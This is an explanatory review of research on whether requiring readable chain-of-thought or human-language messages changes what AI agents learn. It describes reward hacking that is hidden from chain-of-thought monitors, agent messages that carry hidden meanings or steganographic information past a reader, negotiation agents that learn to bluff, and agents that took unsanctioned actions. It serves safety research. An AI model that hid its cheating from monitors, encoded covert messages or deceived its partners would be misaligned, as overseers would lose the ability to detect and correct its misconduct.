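# Does requiring human-readable reasoning or messages change what AI agents learn to do?

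## What it means to require readable reasoning or messages

A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers a question or edits a file, and AI agents that work together may send one another messages. A *legibility requirement* is any training rule or design that makes this intermediate text readable by people. Developers want readable text mostly so that someone can check what an agent is about to do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's system for reading the agents' reasoning was not running at the time, and OpenAI has said that the system would probably have caught the actions.

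Requiring readable reasoning or messages can reduce accuracy. Whether it also changes the strategies that agents learn is a separate question. This is hard to study because the obvious place to look for a change is the text, which the requirement directly affects.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action based on what it has observed. For a language model solving a word problem, the observation is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) scores an agent's attempts with a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or action.

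*Chain of thought* (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its answer or action. When training rewards only the outcome, nobody grades the CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the numbers passing between the layers of the network, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. The CoT can therefore contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. It tends to be in ordinary language because the model first learned from a great deal of human text, but outcome reward alone does nothing to keep it that way.

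A *message channel* lets one agent send symbols that another agent sees at its next turn. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which sending a message carries no penalty and has no direct effect on the game. The agents' networks start out random, so the symbols mean nothing until the agents learn a use for them in training.

### Five kinds of requirement

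The mildest requirement is that text stay close to human language. This guards against language drift, in which agents' messages move away from human wording or meaning during training. It does not specify what the agent should write about.

Rewarding good steps goes further. It is a form of *process supervision*, which means giving feedback on the intermediate steps as well as, or instead of, the result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), people marked the first major mistake in a model's solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. A second model learned to predict these labels so that it could score new steps during training.

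Another approach is to penalise bad steps. A second model, called a *CoT monitor*, reads the chain of thought, and the agent loses reward when the monitor flags misconduct. The usual target is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. If the agent keeps hacking but its chain of thought no longer shows the intent, this is *concealed reward hacking* (the literature says "obfuscated").

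A developer can also reward text for predicting the output, regardless of its content. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) sample several chains of thought for the same prompt and give more reward when an output is more probable after its own chain than after the others. This method needs no labels, and a chain that plainly states a plan to cheat can score as well as one that plans an honest solution.

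To train a model on written reasons, a developer collects explanations of how to reach an answer and trains the model to imitate them. Uesato and colleagues did this with human-written solutions to school mathematics problems, where the alternative was to train on the final answers alone.

These rules encourage different behavior, which is easy to miss when they are all called transparency. An empty chain of thought avoids any penalty for bad content, but it earns no reward for informative content and doesn't imitate worked solutions.

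### Readable, complete and faithful

Text can be readable without being very useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades reasoning from 0 to 4 on each of two properties. *Legibility* is whether the user can follow the text, which has to be in the language of the prompt. *Coverage* is how completely the written reasoning includes the steps that lead to the answer. Filler such as "let's think dot by dot" scores zero for coverage, however easy it is to read. A full derivation written in Chinese in response to an English question scores zero for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage, because it contains every step.

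The gap also appears in practice. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short programming problems, rewarding it only for passing tests. A judge model then gave its chains of thought a perfect 4.0 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage, meaning that they were easy to read but left out most of the reasoning needed to reach the code.

A third property, *faithfulness*, is how far the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Such an explanation may be worse than none. They also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading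 an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

Coverage concerns what a reader would need and faithfulness concerns what the model used, so a text can easily have one without the other. A written diagnosis might go through symptoms and laboratory values, reach the right disease by steps a doctor could follow, and omit that the patient's sex influenced the model's answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested for this by comparing a model's answers with and without a given attribute in the prompt. On a hard diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without writing,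 but the chains of thought almost never mentioned it. Conversely, if a model guesses and writes "I guessed", its text is faithful but contains no derivation. Emmons and colleagues still give such text full marks for coverage on multiple-choice questions, as a special case.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from successive points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two self-checks that look nearly interchangeable. One had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, but in the other the model found a sign error in the placement of a point, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

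Messages between agents can also mislead an observer. Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages carried information about what the sender would do next but had no effect on the other agent's behaviour. Someone reading the messages would have wrongly concluded that the agents were using them to coordinate.

### Four possible effects, and how to tell them apart

Suppose a developer requires a cheating agent's reasoning or messages to be readable. The requirement may have no effect. The agent may keep its strategy but describe it in other words, such as a euphemism or a private code, or stop writing down the reasoning behind it. Or it may learn a different strategy, as the developer hoped. Rewording or omitting the reasoning is worse than no effect, because the agent still cheats and the monitor catches less of it.

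In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) sort attempts at a programming task into a grid by whether the chain of thought describes a cheat and whether the code cheats. If a model conceals its cheating, training it to write more informative text can lead to *revelation*, where it keeps cheating but describes the cheat, or to *replacement*, where it switches to ordinary reasoning and correct code. The outcome depends on what the model can already do. Training that only makes existing behaviour more or less common cannot lead to replacement if the model never produces an ordinary solution. If the model instead describes its cheats openly, penalising cheating in the chain of thought can lead to honest work or to concealment. The grid cannot distinguish a model that rewords its descriptions of cheating from one that omits them, since both leave a harmless-looking chain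 of thought above code that cheats.

To separate all four, a researcher needs two training runs that differ only in the requirement. Both should use the same starting model, tasks and outcome reward, and preferably be repeated with several random seeds. The researcher also needs a measure of behaviour that does not rely on the text. In their information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues show the model two unit tests and hold back a third. They count code as a hack if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden one, regardless of the chain of thought. They then train the same model under different mixes of reward and compare hacking rates.

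A comparison run without the readability requirement is important but easy to neglect. In two environments, one in mathematics and one in translating theorems into formal code, chains of thought came to look like genuine work even when the answers cheated, although the reward included no monitor. Comparing only the results before and after adding a monitor would have wrongly attributed the whole change to the monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning look safe, partly because habits learned in the outputs spread to the reasoning. A run that penalises reasoning therefore has to be compared with one that penalises neither reasoning nor outputs, because a run that penalises outputs is not a clean baseline.

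Separating rewording from silence takes an intervention on the text, such as making the model answer without writing anything first. If the plan is still there in disguise, the cheat should mostly fail once the text is gone. Roughly, the patterns to look for are these:

| Effect of the requirement | Cheating, by hidden test | Cheating the monitor sees | Cheating with the text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
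| None | Same | Same | Same |
| Same strategy, other words | Same | Less | Mostly fails |
| Same strategy, reasoning unwritten | Same | Less | Survives |
| Different strategy | Less | Less | Little left to test |

Real runs will be less clear-cut. An agent might swap one cheat for another, and a hidden test would show no change. Within a single run, some cheating can also be replaced while the rest becomes easier or harder to spot.

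Once training is known to have changed a model, another test can show whether the change is in its reasoning or in how it turns reasoning into code. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues took a model that hacked and hid it, and trained it for informative reasoning. They then had both the old and retrained models write code from the retrained model's chains of thought. The retrained model's code was truly correct 48.2% of the time and the old model's 47.6%, compared with only 12.0% when the old model used its own chains. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in the reasoning, since the old model could already turn good reasoning into good code but seldom produced such reasoning itself.

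### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers but resembles a coding experiment that OpenAI reported in 2025. An agent receives a reward of 1 when its program passes the visible tests and 0 when it fails. A genuine solution passes 40% of the time. A shortcut that games the tests passes 95% of the time if the agent plans it in writing and 70% if it doesn't. The developer then subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the chain of thought contains a plan to cheat, and for now the monitor detects every such plan.

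| Strategy | Average reward, no penalty | With the penalty | With the penalty, if the unwritten shortcut is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| Shortcut, planned in writing | **0.95** | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shortcut, unwritten | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.20 |

With no penalty, the written shortcut scores highest. The penalty cuts its score to 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, below the genuine solution, and the unwritten shortcut then scores highest. The agent still cheats, but its chain of thought no longer shows it. The last column differs only in that the shortcut succeeds just 20% of the time without writing, and there the same penalty leads the agent to do the task honestly.

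In the middle column, a larger penalty doesn't lead the agent to the genuine solution. Once the penalty passes 0.25, the agent does better by taking the shortcut without writing its plan, and raising the penalty on written plans further doesn't affect the 0.70. When the unwritten shortcut is hard, the written one remains the best option until the penalty reaches 0.55, after which the genuine solution is best. A penalty of 0.4 would therefore lead the agent to conceal its plan in the first case and have no effect in the second.

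Rewarding informative reasoning can make the genuine solution score highest. Suppose the developer keeps the 0.6 penalty and adds a bonus for reasoning that predicts the code. The genuine solution and the written shortcut get the full bonus, and the unwritten shortcut gets none. Any bonus above 0.30 lifts the genuine solution past the unwritten shortcut's 0.70, while the written shortcut stays 0.05 below the genuine solution whatever the size of the bonus. Without the penalty, the same bonus would favour the written shortcut.

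The example makes the developer's problem look easier than it is in at least two ways. It makes the strong assumption that the monitor is perfect. If the agent can describe the shortcut in words that the monitor passes, it keeps the full 0.95, which is more than any other strategy in the table earns. The example also assumes that training always finds the strategy with the highest reward, but training can only reinforce what the agent tries. In the programming experiments of the information-theory paper, the researchers first fine-tuned their models on a few examples of test-gaming code so that the models would explore cheating as well as honest solutions.

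Still, the example isolates the question behind most of the disagreement, which is whether the agent needs to write out its reasoning to carry out the bad strategy. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a necessity to think out loud, where a model cannot do the task otherwise, from a propensity to do so, where it writes its reasoning down out of habit. A penalty can break the habit without much loss to the agent. If the agent needs the writing, it has to either cheat less successfully or disguise its reasoning.

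Bürger and colleagues show that this distinction is too coarse, because a model may need to write to do the task without needing to write about the monitored property. For example, a model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but can then let the patient's age influence the diagnosis in a single step that does not appear in the text. They sort cases into four levels. At the first, the model may not need the text at all. At the second, it needs the text to reach the answer. At the third, it cannot process the monitored property separately from the text. At the fourth, processing the property takes many consecutive steps of computation. They found monitoring failures at the first three levels. They did not test the fourth, but conjecture that the text becomes reliable there if the run of steps is long enough.

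The 0.70 is the success rate of an agent that writes whatever it likes except the plan to cheat. Its success rate may be far lower when it writes nothing. A long deception with several stages probably takes a lot of planning, unlike hard-coding the expected results of two visible tests, which takes very little.

The figure also depends on the model. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought than its predecessors could. As that ability grows, models can take more shortcuts without writing out their reasoning. A penalty that led one model to the genuine solution could then lead its successor to take a shortcut that doesn't appear in its chain of thought.

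## Keeping agents' messages in human language

Agents whose messages don't have to stay close to human language are a useful baseline for seeing what that requirement changes. They must invent their own way to communicate, which researchers call *emergent communication* and often study in a *referential game*. In this game, a speaker sees an object and sends one or more symbols, a listener picks an object, and both earn a reward if the pick is right.

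Suppose the speaker happens to send symbol 14 for a red triangle before any symbol has a meaning, and the listener happens to pick the red triangle. Training then makes both choices more likely, and after many rounds "14" means red triangle to those two agents. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else could learn their code.

### Codes that agents invent

By 2017 several papers had reported that agents in such games were developing language that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with a two-agent game. The answerer sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. Each attribute has four values, which makes 64 objects. The questioner can't see the object but has a task, such as finding its colour and shape. The two exchange single symbols over two rounds, and then the questioner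 guesses both attributes. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the whole guess is right and −10 otherwise.

The agents were small recurrent networks with no prior training in language. The researchers trained them on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar attributes in new ways. They also varied how many symbols each agent could use and whether the answerer kept a memory of the earlier round.

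| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents solved the training task perfectly, but in different ways. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the question and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, as if both agents had memorised a codebook. The codebook had two entries for the red filled triangle, 14-31 and 40-1, but none for new objects.

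The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one word per attribute and one per value, but they didn't use them that way. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer's last symbol meant nothing without the one before it. The agents used each symbol consistently, in a code a person could write out as a short dictionary, only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. For example, the questioner always used the same symbol to ask for colour, and the reply "1" to that symbol always meant blue.

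So a restriction on the channel changed the agents' strategy, and training accuracy did not show this. It is less clear how large the effect is and which restriction caused it. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, found that results varied significantly between runs, which Kottur and colleagues had not reported. They also thought the earlier test was too easy, because agents with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could identify a new red filled triangle without having separate words for its attributes. Their own test held out whole pairs of attributes, and they ran each setting 16 times. Agents with the smallest vocabulary and no memory still did best, but removing memory alone made little difference, which suggests that the limit on vocabulary mattered more.

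Cogswell and colleagues also changed the agents' code without restricting the channel. They trained five questioners and five answerers together and periodically replaced one of each with an untrained network. A newcomer earns reward sooner if the existing code is easy to learn, and a code with reusable parts is easier to learn than a codebook. In the best configuration, accuracy on new combinations rose from 13% to 46%.

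### English under a task reward

None of these codes is English, and a person would need the dictionary to follow them. The alternative is to start with agents that already write English and try to keep them writing it. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a game that makes drift away from English easy to measure. One agent reads a French sentence and writes an English message. Another reads only that message and writes a German sentence. Both agents first learned from human translations, so the messages began as ordinary English.

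The researchers then trained the pair together on photo captions. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second agent gave to the correct German sentence, so the reward did not depend on whether the message was English. They scored both the message and the final German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU of English message | BLEU of German output |
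|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German-writing agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and picture constraint | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and fluency constraint | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward and both constraints | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by 8 points and the English got worse by 15. For a photo of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The other agent still wrote in good German that an older man in black was looking at the table.

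Some words also acquired new meanings. In one run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child". The training data never linked the two words, so the agents must have formed the convention while training together.

The fluency constraint adds a second term to the reward, the log-probability that a separate language model gives to the English message:

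R = log p(correct German | message) + β log p(message is English)

Here β sets how much fluency counts. Any fluent sentence satisfies this term, even if it has nothing to do with the intended message. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which the intended message is about two elephants and a lion, but the agent sends "democracy is a political system". To address this, the picture constraint rewards messages that an image-retrieval model can match to the photo the caption describes.

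Their trained agents drifted less than that, but in the same direction. Agents with only the fluency constraint overused common tokens, especially quotation marks. Their messages scored slightly higher on the language model's measure of fluency than those of agents with both constraints, but were further from the human translation, so a developer who tracked only fluency would have picked the worse set of messages.

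Agents that had to write sensible English produced better German than agents that could write anything, so drifting from English was not necessary for good performance here. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes that training had to search. A system that translated French directly into German scored higher, at 30.7, so passing everything through a message did reduce translation quality, but requiring the message to be readable did not reduce it further.

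### Fluent sentences with private meanings

BLEU measures how closely a message resembles a human translation, not whether people and the listening agent understand it the same way. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested this directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* by putting people in the listener's place. The speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and the listener has to pick the one described. The researchers trained speakers in several ways, then used pairs of similar scenes to compare how well each speaker did with its training partner and with people.

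| How the speaker learned | Correct with training partner | Correct with people |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, with an invented code | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and task reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen caption model, with the reward used only to choose among 20 of its captions | 83% | 86% |

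People choosing between two scenes did no better than chance (50%) with the invented code, which worked best between agents. Speakers that began with English remained somewhat useful to people, but task reward made most of them less useful to people and more useful to their partner agents. The exception was the speaker in the last row, where the reward could affect only which caption it sent, not how it wrote.

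Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways messages can drift. *Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar, as in "it is camping camping". *Semantic drift* means the message no longer fits what it describes, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. *Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what a person takes a message to mean and what the partner takes it to mean. A language model can detect structural drift, and a model that also receives the image can detect semantic drift. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because it depends on the task and on how people would interpret the message.

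To test whether pragmatic drift can happen by itself, the researchers limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so every possible message was fluent and true. The speaker learned only which caption to send. The researchers let training adjust more and more of the two agents.

| What the task reward could change | Correct with training partner | Correct with people |
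|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Choice of caption and speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Choice of caption and both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

As the agents adapted to each other, the listening agent got 8 points better at picking the target image and people got 4 points worse, although all the messages were still human captions. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the listening agent picked correctly. The two agents had added something to the sentence's ordinary meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that it might have meant a yellow hat, or even that the target image had darker pixels.

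The sentence is grammatical and true, so someone supervising the agents by reading their messages would have no reason to suspect that it carried anything else. The effect was modest, since people still chose correctly 88% of the time. Most of the information the listener used was therefore available to them too. These agents also shared a goal and had no reason to hide anything. Agents that bargain against each other may gain from misleading their partner.

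Two agents can develop a private convention only if both can adjust, so one remedy is to stop the listener from learning. The researchers trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it, and used it to reward new speakers. Human accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a penalty for moving away from the caption model, but fell slightly, from 71% to 68%, for one that learned captioning and the task together. A speaker can still learn a frozen listener's quirks. Even the speaker that did best with the frozen listener scored 93% with it and 86% with people.

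### Mixing human examples into training

Another approach is to keep showing the agents human language while they learn the task. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an early version, in which the speaker alternated between playing the referential game and labelling images with their usual names. Many of the speaker's symbols kept their usual meanings in the game, so people could interpret them directly.

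The timing of the human examples also matters. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared agents that imitated human examples before practising with each other for reward (*self-play*) with agents that did the reverse. Imitating first worked better, and a very small version of the game, with ten words and ten things to name, suggests why. The examples covered only some of the words. Agents that learned those words first gave sensible meanings to the rest during self-play. Agents that had already invented a full code changed only the words in the examples, so several words ended up with the same meaning and the code no longer worked.

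In a harder game, where the speaker described photos in English and the listener chose among ten, agents that kept alternating between imitation and self-play did much better than agents that did one round of each. Each stretch of self-play usually made them worse at understanding human descriptions, but the next stretch of imitation more than made up for it. In this setting, drift tended to return whenever agents trained on the task reward alone, so one round of imitation at the start was not enough to prevent it.

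Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used a language model instead of people as the source of examples. Their agents played two team games. In one they hunted prey on a grid, and in the other they did a simulated search and rescue with teammates who had different abilities. Language-model agents first played text versions of the games, and the researchers recorded the sentences those agents sent in each situation.

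New agents then trained with reinforcement learning and sent each message as a list of 256 numbers. An extra training term pulled each list towards the numerical representation of the sentence a language-model agent had sent in the same situation. A person reads a message by looking up the recorded sentence with the nearest representation.

These agents learned to finish the rescue game in fewer steps than any of the alternatives, and in the grid game they roughly matched the best alternative. These results don't show that readability helped. Li and colleagues point out that the recorded sentences came from agents that already played well, so imitating the sentences also taught the new agents something about how to act. A fair test of readability would need an unreadable code carrying the same hints.

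The researchers also teamed two trained agents with one language-model agent they had not encountered before. The scores below are the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Trained agents' messages | Grid, seeing nearby cells | Grid, seeing only their own cell | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to human language | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Learned code with no link to language | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
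| None | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Messages close to human language helped in the grid game but not in the harder rescue game, where the code unrelated to human language did better. Each figure is an average over 24 episodes with a wide spread, so the smaller differences may well be noise. The new partner was a language model standing in for a person, so the results are weak evidence about teamwork with people.

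The messages were also less readable in situations that the examples didn't cover. When the researchers supplied sentences for 75% of situations, messages in the remaining situations had a similarity of 0.67 to the matching sentence, where 1 is a perfect match. With sentences for 25% of situations, the similarity was 0.19. Even a message with high similarity can contain an error that matters. In one test, the prey was at position (1,1), which the agents had not encountered in training, and the sentence nearest to the agents' message placed it at (1,0).

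Later work also connects reinforcement learning agents' messages to human language. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they observe and to understand such descriptions while learning to act. These agents outperformed agents that invented their own codes and adapted better to new partners. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a three-way conflict between task performance, short messages and human readability. They compress messages into a small set of symbols, then use text from a language model to tie the symbols to human concepts.

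These methods start with agents that don't know a human language and move them towards one. Language models that train together on a shared reward are already fluent, so the experiments by Lee and Lazaridou and their colleagues are a closer guide to what might happen to their messages. But today's models know English far better than the small networks of 2019 and 2020, which probably makes garbled messages less likely, although reasoning models trained on outcomes do sometimes mix languages. Better English wouldn't prevent pragmatic drift, which can affect even correct sentences such as "Mike has a hat".

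### How much a readable message can carry

Suppose, as in the hat example, that a speaker can choose among *k* messages that are equally acceptable to whoever checks them. The choice can then carry up to log₂ *k* bits of information beyond the messages' literal meaning. The limit is 1 bit for two acceptable wordings and 3 bits for eight.

The speaker that was limited to human captions had up to five for each scene, so its choice among them could carry up to about 2.3 bits beyond the caption's literal meaning. Identifying one of two scenes takes only 1 bit. In principle, a pair of agents could solve the game by using the choice of caption as a code, and a reader who checked that every caption was true would not notice.

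Longer texts can hide more information. Fifty sentences with four acceptable wordings each can encode up to 100 bits, enough for a twelve-character password. Agents reach this limit only if they share a code and can choose freely among the wordings. If one of two wordings is natural and has to appear 90% of the time, the choice carries about 0.47 bits instead of 1. A fluency constraint reduces hidden capacity in this way by penalizing unusual wordings, but some capacity remains as long as the speaker has any choice.

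Systems can learn in training to use such room without anyone intending it. The best-known case is CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as aerial photos into street maps. One network turns photos into maps, and another turns the maps back into photos. The maps have to look like real maps, and the round trip has to reproduce the original photo. The designers hoped this would force the map to represent what was in the photo.

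Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reproduced photos contained details that seemed to be missing from the maps. One photo showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, and the dots were reproduced perfectly even though the map was plain grey in that spot. When the researchers boosted the map's contrast, they found faint variation in areas that had looked blank. The map-making network was storing the photo's details in differences too small to see, and the other network had learned to reconstruct the photo from them.

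Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which a person can't see, disrupted the reproduced photo almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map with ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reproduction. The visible map mattered much less. They could make the second network produce a photo of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map.

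The two training goals made this almost unavoidable. A map doesn't record roof colours or individual trees, so many different photos correspond to the same map, and an ordinary map doesn't hold enough information to recreate the original photo exactly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as one where the network meets the requirement without learning the translation its designers wanted. A developer could adapt the noise test to text by rewriting each message in other words with the same meaning and checking whether the receiving agent still does as well. If the agent does worse, it was using something in the wording that a reader would miss.

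Human-readable intermediate outputs can also leak information even when training doesn't reward it. A *concept bottleneck model* classifies an image by first scoring a list of concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicting the answer from those scores alone. A person can supposedly follow the decision by reading the scores.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all the 4s and 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A predictor given only those correct values would be right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69%.

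The scores carried extra information because they were probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. An image scored as having a 2% chance of being a 4 differs from one scored at 0.1%, and such differences reveal a good deal about the digit's shape. The network that produced the scores was trained first, without the odd-or-even task, so its training didn't reward it for passing along anything useful for that task. Its scores still contained more information than their labels suggested, and the next network learned to use it.

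*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. Let *y* be the right answer, *c* the yes-or-no concepts and *ĉ* the probabilities. Leakage is how much the probabilities reduce uncertainty about the answer once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H measures uncertainty in bits. In the digit example, odd and even were equally common and the concepts were always "no", so the first term is 1 bit. A predictor that is right 69% of the time leaves at most about 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.11 bits per image leaked through scores that should have carried none.

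Leakage gets worse when the readable concepts leave out information the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but the model had scores for only two. A network given the correct values of those two scored 0.875 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The concept model, whose two steps were trained together, scored 0.999 because its scores for those two concepts also carried information about the third. Similarly, CycleGAN's training goal required more information than a proper map could hold.

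Chu and colleagues proposed giving CycleGAN an extra image channel to remove the need for hiding information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried a similar fix, adding a free slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not consistently take up that concept, and the named concepts still carried information about one another. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the fine differences, but they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more than expected.

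Some researchers now argue against trying to remove all leakage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete in practice. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either leak or get many of them wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and shows that training can encourage this kind.

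That standard suits a doctor who wants a useful second opinion and can correct it. It is less reassuring for someone who reads agents' messages to catch misconduct, because a model can respond properly to every correction and still base part of its decision on information the reader never sees.

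## Bargaining and bluffing in plain language

Unlike most of the agents in the previous section, agents that negotiate against each other can gain from sending a false message. Requiring readable language can help people recognise these lies without teaching agents to lie less, because lying stays just as rewarding unless someone who recognises the lie acts on that knowledge.

### Pretending to want the books

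Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide a pool of books, hats and balls with a partner. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each side, but neither side knows how much the other values each item, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practised against a copy of the imitation agent, with its own points as the reward.

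To preserve the English, the researchers froze the partner, because the messages moved away from human language when both agents learned. They also gave the learning agent another round of imitation after every four reinforcement learning updates. Some agents also simulated how the conversation might end after each of ten candidate messages, then sent the one with the best average score.

| Agent | Points against the imitation agent | Points against people | Deals with people |
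|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning ahead | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that used both methods bargained hardest. It scored more points than its human partners, but they often chose to get nothing rather than give in.

The agent also learned to bluff. In one game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for only the hats, as if this were a compromise. It got all 10 of its possible points, and the person got 6.

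Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this, although nobody had designed the agents to deceive. They didn't report how often each type of agent did it, so it isn't clear how much of the deception came from reinforcement learning and how much from planning ahead.

The opening offer contains no false statement, but it misleads by suggesting that the agent wants the books when it doesn't. Although the transcript is readable, a person would also need to see the agent's private values to detect the bluff.

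Imitating people may have discouraged bluffing a little. The people in the training data were generally honest, so the imitation agent would give deceptive messages a low probability. But this effect depends on whom the agent imitates. Imitating good poker players would keep the English just as readable but wouldn't discourage bluffing.

### Separating the offer from the wording

Reinforcement learning on words changes an agent's strategy and its language together. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separated the two. Its agents haggled over items from Craigslist, a site for classified ads. One part of the agent chose a *dialogue act*, such as "propose $150", and another found a suitable human-written sentence to express it. Reinforcement learning could change only the choice of act.

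The researchers compared this with ordinary training on words, rewarding both agents for getting a good price. People then haggled with the agents and rated how human they seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Human partners scored 4.3.

| Agent | Human-likeness before and after reinforcement learning | Deals before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on words | 3.0 → 1.7 | 75% → 31% |
| Trained on dialogue acts | 3.3 → 2.8 | 84% → 22% |

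The agent trained on words repeated itself so much that its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. The agent trained on acts kept its variety, but it learned to name a price and refuse to change it. Its training partner usually gave in after a few turns, but people got annoyed. A failed negotiation earned a reward of −1, so with people the agent would have averaged about −0.56, down from −0.11 before reinforcement learning.

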